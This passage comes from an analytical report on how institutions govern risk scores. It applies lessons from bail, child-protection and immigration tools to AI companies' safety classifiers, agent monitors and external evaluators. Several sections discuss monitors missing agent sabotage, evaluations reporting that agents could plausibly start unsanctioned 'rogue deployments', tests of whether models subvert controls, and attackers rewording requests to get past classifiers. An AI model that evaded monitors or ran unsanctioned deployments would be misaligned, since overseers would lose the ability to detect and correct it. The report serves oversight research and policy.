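Child-protection staff have also responded to scores in different ways. In a trial in Larimer County, teams with access to a score investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without one. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Both trials found signs that children were safer, so a score can help even if staff do not follow it mechanically.

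Meta's reversal in January 2025 differed in that the software kept making decisions, rather than staff returning to their own judgement. Management raised the confidence threshold for removing a post. One announcement changed practice across two platforms, whereas Kentucky's legislature could not get most judges to keep following its advice. The people running a centralised system can loosen it as quickly as they tightened it.

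These cases suggest that people do not inevitably defer to a score. Bail judges are independent, and Allegheny's screeners had information that the score lacked. ICE officers worked under supervisors who overruled many of their releases, and they kept following advice to detain. Practice may drift back to old habits when many people decide independently, and stick to the default when a hierarchy or a program enforces it, though this is an inference from a handful of institutions.

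### When a binding score is an improvement

Making a score binding helps if the overrides it prevents would mostly have been mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made override decisions no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version.

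*Man and machine* describes 62 judges, apparently the same ones. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or violent charges involving an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Requiring all 62 to follow the algorithm would have prevented many bad overrides, along with the useful ones.

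Whether a judge or an algorithm makes better decisions can depend on how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, which better data would not settle. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) compared a judge's decisions with the recommendations that accompany the Public Safety Assessment. The judge did better unless a bad outcome, such as a new crime, was treated as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

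The best argument for a firm default comes from Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 29 screeners before and after the tool arrived and found that racial gaps varied less from screener to screener afterwards. Among children with the same potential for later maltreatment, they estimate that the gap in investigations between Black and white children narrowed from about 9 or 10 percentage points to between 6 and 7. The lasting improvement was among high scorers, most of whom fell under the default.

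Full automation might undo that gain. The Pulitzer Center reports a simulation-based estimate that the tool, used alone, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children, a gap of about 17 percentage points. The comparison groups differ from those of Rittenhouse and colleagues. Still, the two findings together suggest that a default that people can reject may treat families more equally than either unaided judgement or the score alone.

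In Kentucky, uneven compliance apparently widened the racial gap. Judges overrode the tool more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed it more, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of Albright's earlier paper. Neither difference would have arisen if all judges had always followed the tool.

Kentucky has also tried a binding rule, automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences without requiring bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People can disagree about whether this was a good trade-off, but the state made it openly and researchers could measure the result. When a score gradually becomes binding, nobody has chosen the trade-off,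 and there may be no clear start date from which to measure its effects.

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The cases differ greatly in volume. Allegheny's hotline received about 300 reports a week in 2017, while Anthropic's monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Research on how officials respond to a score applies to those 50. Filters decide the rest, and ICE's experience is more relevant there because changing a setting changed the outcome for thousands of people. High volume also makes testing easier. Meta can test a classifier silently and have people re-examine a random sample of its decisions, but a county can hardly investigate families at random to find out what it missed.

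Some reviewers at AI companies also make a different type of judgement from those made in Allegheny and Kentucky. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly covered diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, while research on people's reluctance to follow algorithms has mostly covered forecasts, such as who will miss court. An OpenAI employee judging whether a user will attack someone is making a forecast. A person reading an agent's transcript to find out whether it deleted files is doing something closer to diagnosis, because the event has either happened or not. The frequent overrides in Allegheny and Kentucky are therefore weak evidence that people who review agents will avoid automation bias.

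Summaries could make people more likely to trust a tool too much. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a summary of the inputs might have helped staff notice the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the original records. Anthropic's software summarises some flags before a person sees them, and those summaries could have either effect.

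Adversaries limit which practices AI companies can safely copy from public agencies. Someone attacking an AI model can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Defendants have less room to do this because they cannot change their criminal records, although pretrial officers in Virginia sometimes adjusted the answers on a defendant's behalf. Kentucky could publish its cut-off of 14 points without making the checklist useless, but publishing the exact threshold of a weapons classifier would help attackers look for gaps. A classifier may also perform worse once attackers have adapted to it. The threshold is still a policy choice, and most of the people it affects are not attackers.

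Government agencies, like companies, can keep their scoring methods secret. ICE's method stayed hidden until Evans and Koulish published it in 2020. But outsiders obtained ICE's decision records under freedom-of-information law, which covers federal agencies but not private companies. Hausman used those records to estimate the effect of the 2017 edit without the agency's cooperation. Records of what an institution, public or private, did with each score can reveal a de facto policy even when the formula is secret.

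Outside review of AI companies depends heavily on their consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed internal agents with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR cannot order a company to act on this finding, whereas a federal judge could order ICE to change its practices, although ICE's New York office then barely changed them.

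Flags on AI agents differ from those in all the other cases because they concern software. An agent blocked by mistake can usually just try again, so a company can set a low threshold and let a program act on the flags. The agent needs no hearing, although its user may lose time, and a flag on a customer's agent could count against the customer. The selective labels problem is almost the same as in child protection. If people read only the transcripts that a monitor and its filters pass on, the company will learn much about the monitor's false positives but very little about the sabotage it missed.

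## How AI companies and deployers could govern classifier outputs and monitor flags

An AI company can govern its flags in most of the ways a careful public agency would govern a risk score. Unlike an agency, it can also rerun last month's cases at a different threshold and count what would have changed. Each of the eight controls below responds to a problem from the earlier cases. Nobody has tested these controls at an AI company by applying them to some flags and not others, so the last column rates the evidence that the problem exists. That evidence is generally stronger than the evidence that the control would fix it.

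| Control | Problem it addresses | Evidence for the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner and a written reason for each threshold | Settings change and nobody answers for it | Descriptive (ICE, Colorado) |
| Separate approval of the score and of the action | Attaching an action to a score changes decisions | Causal (Kentucky) |
| An expiry date | Temporary arrangements become permanent | Thin (Dane County) |
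| Equal effort to follow or override | Disagreeing takes more work | One small experiment; descriptive in Allegheny |
| A log of decisions, with reasons | Nobody can tell agreement from habit | Descriptive (ICE, Virginia) |
| Random review of unflagged cases | Missed harm never enters the records | Strong (selective labels in child protection and bail) |
| Appeal to someone who can reverse the result | Mistakes repeat, and the people affected cannot correct them | Descriptive (Meta) |
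| Incident reviews that count false alarms | One visible miss moves a threshold | Descriptive (OpenAI, Anthropic) |

### Setting a threshold and the action attached to it

The threshold's owner should be a person with the authority to change it and the duty to defend it. ICE's risk tool had no such owner when the agency edited it in 2017.

The written reason should include the trade-off that the threshold implies. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the formula for weighing errors also works backwards. Acting only above a probability of *p* makes sense if a false positive is

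*p* / (1 − *p*)

times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.80 for removing a post therefore implies that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as leaving a violating post up, and 0.95 implies nineteen times. A threshold of 0.02 for sending a transcript to a reviewer implies that a wasted review is about a fiftieth as bad as a missed problem. Many classifiers' scores are not accurate probabilities, in which case the owner can use counts of both errors from a test instead.

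If an owner wouldn't defend the implied ratio, they probably chose the threshold for another reason, such as the number of reviewers available. That may be a good reason, but it should be in the record so that whoever controls the budget can see it.

Approving the score separately from the action matters because a classifier can be good enough for one use but not another. If one flag in twelve is correct, the flags may still help staff choose which cases to read, but they would be a terrible basis for bans. One team could certify the classifier's error rates while someone else approves what happens when it flags a case. Any new action would need a new approval, even if the model had not changed. OpenAI's plan to have ChatGPT answer more cautiously after signs of violence is an example of a new action that should require this approval. No study has tested whether a second approval leads to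 better decisions.

Expiry dates suit temporary arrangements like Dane County's bail experiment, but a safety classifier's block on weapons requests should not end because nobody renewed it on time. A safer design keeps the old threshold in force after its expiry date and reports the lapse to a senior manager. A threshold should also come up for renewal when the company replaces the classifier or the model it screens, because the same threshold may then produce different errors. Requiring fresh error counts each time would make renewal less likely to become a formality.

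### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

Allegheny's supervisors have to give a reason when they decide not to investigate a high-scoring family, but not when they decide to investigate. A company could avoid that imbalance by asking reviewers to explain a random tenth of their decisions, whichever way they decided, and by asking only after the decision. Reviewers then couldn't avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the flag.

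The expected benefit of equal effort is modest, because the experiment with emissions tables suggests that it may only replace one kind of error with another. Unequal effort can even be the right choice when one mistake is far worse than the other, such as wrongly dismissing a flag about a biological weapon. The threshold's written record is a good place to explain that choice.

The log should record the score, recommendation, decision, reviewer and time spent for agreements as well as overrides. A company can then compare cases just above and just below a cut-off to see whether the flag itself is driving decisions. It can also notice when reviewers keep rejecting the same sort of flag, which suggests a fault in the classifier. A target for the override rate would make the log less reliable, because reviewers might disagree off the record, as Virginia's pretrial officers could.

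### Reviewing sessions that nobody flagged

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions that the monitor does not flag. Staff read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no problem. If a share *p* of the sessions contained a problem, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* random checks find no problem, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 3/*n*. Here the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1,000 of the million sessions contained a problem. The real number could be zero or 900, and the company can't tell which from this sample.

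The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they recognise only three in four, the 3,000 reviews count as only 2,250, and the limit rises to about 1,330 sessions. A company can estimate its reviewers' recognition rate by slipping transcripts with known problems into the sample.

Random review catches common failures but is likely to miss rare ones. If ten in a million sessions contained sabotage, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 3% chance of including one. Lowering the upper limit on missed sessions from 1,000 to 100 would take 30,000 reviews that all find nothing. At ten minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take one person working full-time about three months (500 hours), and 30,000 would take more than two years.

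It helps to read a larger share of the sessions where a miss would do the most damage. Suppose that in 10,000 of the million sessions, the agent could change live systems or the monitor's own code. If staff read 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the rest and find no misses, the limit is about 30 missed sessions in the dangerous group and about 1,500 in the other. The overall limit is worse than if staff had picked all 3,000 at random from the million, but the company knows much more about the dangerous group.

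The same method is harder to justify for customers' chats than for internal agents, where privacy is much less of a concern. A random sample of unflagged ChatGPT conversations would show how many threats the violence classifier misses, but employees would have to read the private messages of thousands of people who had given no cause for suspicion. A company could reduce the intrusion by removing names and taking a small sample, or by asking users to volunteer their chats, but few people planning an attack are likely to volunteer.

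### Appeals and reviews after something goes wrong

An appeal needs to reach a person who can see the whole case and reverse the result. It should also lead to a fix for whatever caused the error, which the successful appeals over Meta's Colombian cartoon did not. When most appeals against an entry, rule or classifier version succeed, it should automatically go to its owner for review. EU law already bars platforms from deciding content moderation appeals by software alone, but a researcher blocked by an AI model usually has only a feedback form.

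For someone reported to the police, an appeal would have to come later. Once the police confirm that the case is closed, the company could tell the person about the report and let them correct its record of them. There is no evidence on how this would work in practice.

Incident reviews tend to start with harm that a classifier missed. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and said it was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process will mostly collect reports of harm that somebody noticed. It will include harmless people whom a classifier blocked only if the company decides that a burst of false alarms is also an incident. The blocked cancer questions at Fable 5's launch were surely an incident of this kind.

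Before a company adopts new referral criteria after an attack, the review should also estimate how many more people the company would report. The company could apply the proposed criteria to every account it reviewed in the previous year and count the additional people it would have reported. An increase of 30 would be easy to defend, but if the increase is 3,000, managers should at least know that before they promise the public that the new criteria would have caught the killer.

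### Which responses software can decide

Software can reasonably act alone when someone can undo the action quickly and the person affected knows about it.

| Response | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Pause an agent or delay an answer | Software, with an alert to someone who can resume it |
| Send a request to a weaker model | Software, with a notice to the user |
| Add extra checks to an account | Software, with an end date and a person to appeal to |
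| Lock an account for a short time | Software, if a person reviews the lock promptly on request |
| Ban a user permanently | A person who has read the context |
| Report a user to the police | Trained staff who have read the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies |
| Conclude that a model is safe | Named executives, with evidence of what the monitoring would have caught |

Two of these rows need qualifying. A pause can do harm, since an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Engineers can limit the damage by marking the points at which an agent can stop safely. Meta closes more than 100 million accounts in six months in the EU alone, and no company could have a person review every ban at that scale. For suspected fake accounts, an automatic lock that becomes permanent only if nobody contests it is probably the best available compromise.

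The last row is the easiest to overlook because people can conclude that a model is safe without taking any explicit action. Requiring a person to sign that conclusion makes them ask how much the monitor could have missed, though it will not improve the evidence.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Several of these controls depend on people catching the software's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people mostly can't. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about criminal-justice risk scores and Allegheny's tool. For instance, Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review", and Canada requires a person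 to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems.

The argument has two steps. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies ask of them. Second, the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check lets agencies adopt tools that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unfair to use. When a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved the result.

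Green would still let agencies use algorithms with human oversight, but they would have to justify each use in writing. They would need to explain why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A tool that violates basic rights or cannot be trusted would fail this test no matter who supervised it.

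Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code supports the first step, but Allegheny's screeners recognised many faulty scores. People seem able to oversee software when they have information it lacks and enough time to use it, so a company should find out whether its own reviewers have both. It would get the evidence Green asks for by adding cases whose correct answers it already knows to the reviewers' queue.

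Another reply is that human decision-makers serve purposes besides accuracy. They can hear an explanation that the people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate, and they can apologise and put things right. This is a good argument for appeals but a weak one for having someone approve thousands of flags a day, which is the arrangement Green has most reason to criticise.

Public approval is harder to require of companies than of counties, which have voters and public meetings. A company may also need to change the threshold overnight on a classifier that blocks cyberattacks, which would leave no time for public approval. Public hearings may not change the outcome either, since Arkansas held five and then adopted the same algorithm again. Companies also often can't show that oversight works until they have used the tool. A trial with an expiry date would let them gather that evidence, provided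 that they stop or change the tool if the results are bad.

### The EU AI Act and companies that use other companies' systems

The EU's AI Act adopts much of the approach that Green criticises, though with more detail than most of the policies in the survey. Article 14 applies to the design of "high-risk" systems. Their makers must enable the people overseeing them to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use such systems. They must:

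- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months
- tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

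The listed uses include credit scoring, hiring, public benefits, policing and migration. Chatbot safety classifiers and monitors for coding agents are not on the list, so most flags at AI companies probably fall outside both articles. But the articles might apply to an employer that used an agent monitor to judge the staff who run the agents, because the list covers software that evaluates workers' behaviour.

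Article 26 is still a useful checklist for deployers in general. Their main difficulty is that somebody else controls the threshold. A company that uses Claude Code or a vendor's fraud classifier can make an employee responsible for the vendor's default settings, and can ask in the contract for notice before they change. It can also keep a few hundred past cases with known answers and rerun them after every update. If the classifier missed 10 of 200 bad cases last month and misses 40 now, the deployer can tell that something has changed without knowing the threshold.

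### Outside inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that records its reasons and reviews its own misses is still judging itself, and testing the finished model from outside does not solve this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Inspectors need to be inside the company to see these procedures.

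Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It did have a veto over METR's October review.

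The first results show that redactions can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

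METR also used its access to question one of Anthropic's thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether a threshold has been crossed is one of the most useful things an inspector can check, because the company that set it has an interest in finding that nothing has crossed it.

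OpenAI chose four assessors, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. OpenAI had already said that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Each assessor has a different task:

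- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), including failures that the company's monitors missed. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors themselves.
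- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

The publication terms vary. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its agreement, under which OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

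Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This restriction covers the models whose actions only OpenAI's own monitors can catch. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce, which takes no payment for the work, will also report which access requests OpenAI granted or refused.

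Critics consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

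The omission of Slack matters because de facto policies rarely appear in official documents. A message telling reviewers to "skip the mediums this week" would be better evidence of such a policy than any written procedure.

The OpenAI assessments also cover only models in training and internal use. None of the four assignments covers the violence flags, police referrals or blocked requests that affect the public. An inspector could count false alarms most easily in these areas, and the people affected there have the fewest ways of finding out what happened.

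For the controls described here, an inspector needs no new science to check who changed a threshold, how many flags went unread, or whether an appeal reached a person. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement. This objection is strong when an inspector endorses the conclusion that a model is safe, but much weaker for these controls.

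### Cost, delay and secrecy

All of these measures take resources. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and involved some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is little for a company of Anthropic's size, but few organisations have the expertise to do such work, and METR is already doing it for two companies. Even 500 hours of random review could be too much for a small deployer. It should begin with a named owner, a log and a change notice from its vendor, which require very few resources.

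Delay is a more serious objection, because an approval process that takes a week is useless during an attack. Owners need to be able to change a threshold immediately, but the change should expire after perhaps seven days unless a second person approves an extension. Arkansas's "emergency" rule shows how an agency can use urgency to avoid consultation, so the company should count its emergency changes and report the number to its board or inspectors. If most changes are emergencies, the ordinary process is too slow or people are evading it.

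Revealing a threshold can help attackers, but most of the information that matters for accountability is less sensitive. A company could publish when it changed a threshold and in which direction, along with its estimated error rates and the share of appeals that succeeded, and show the exact thresholds only to inspectors. For violence referrals, it could publish how many people it referred and how many of them the police considered a credible threat. Even these figures might help an attacker a little, for instance by revealing when a safeguard became weaker. Publishing them a few months late would remove most of that advantage, and the public would still learn of a change far sooner than ICE's detainees learned of the one that affected them.
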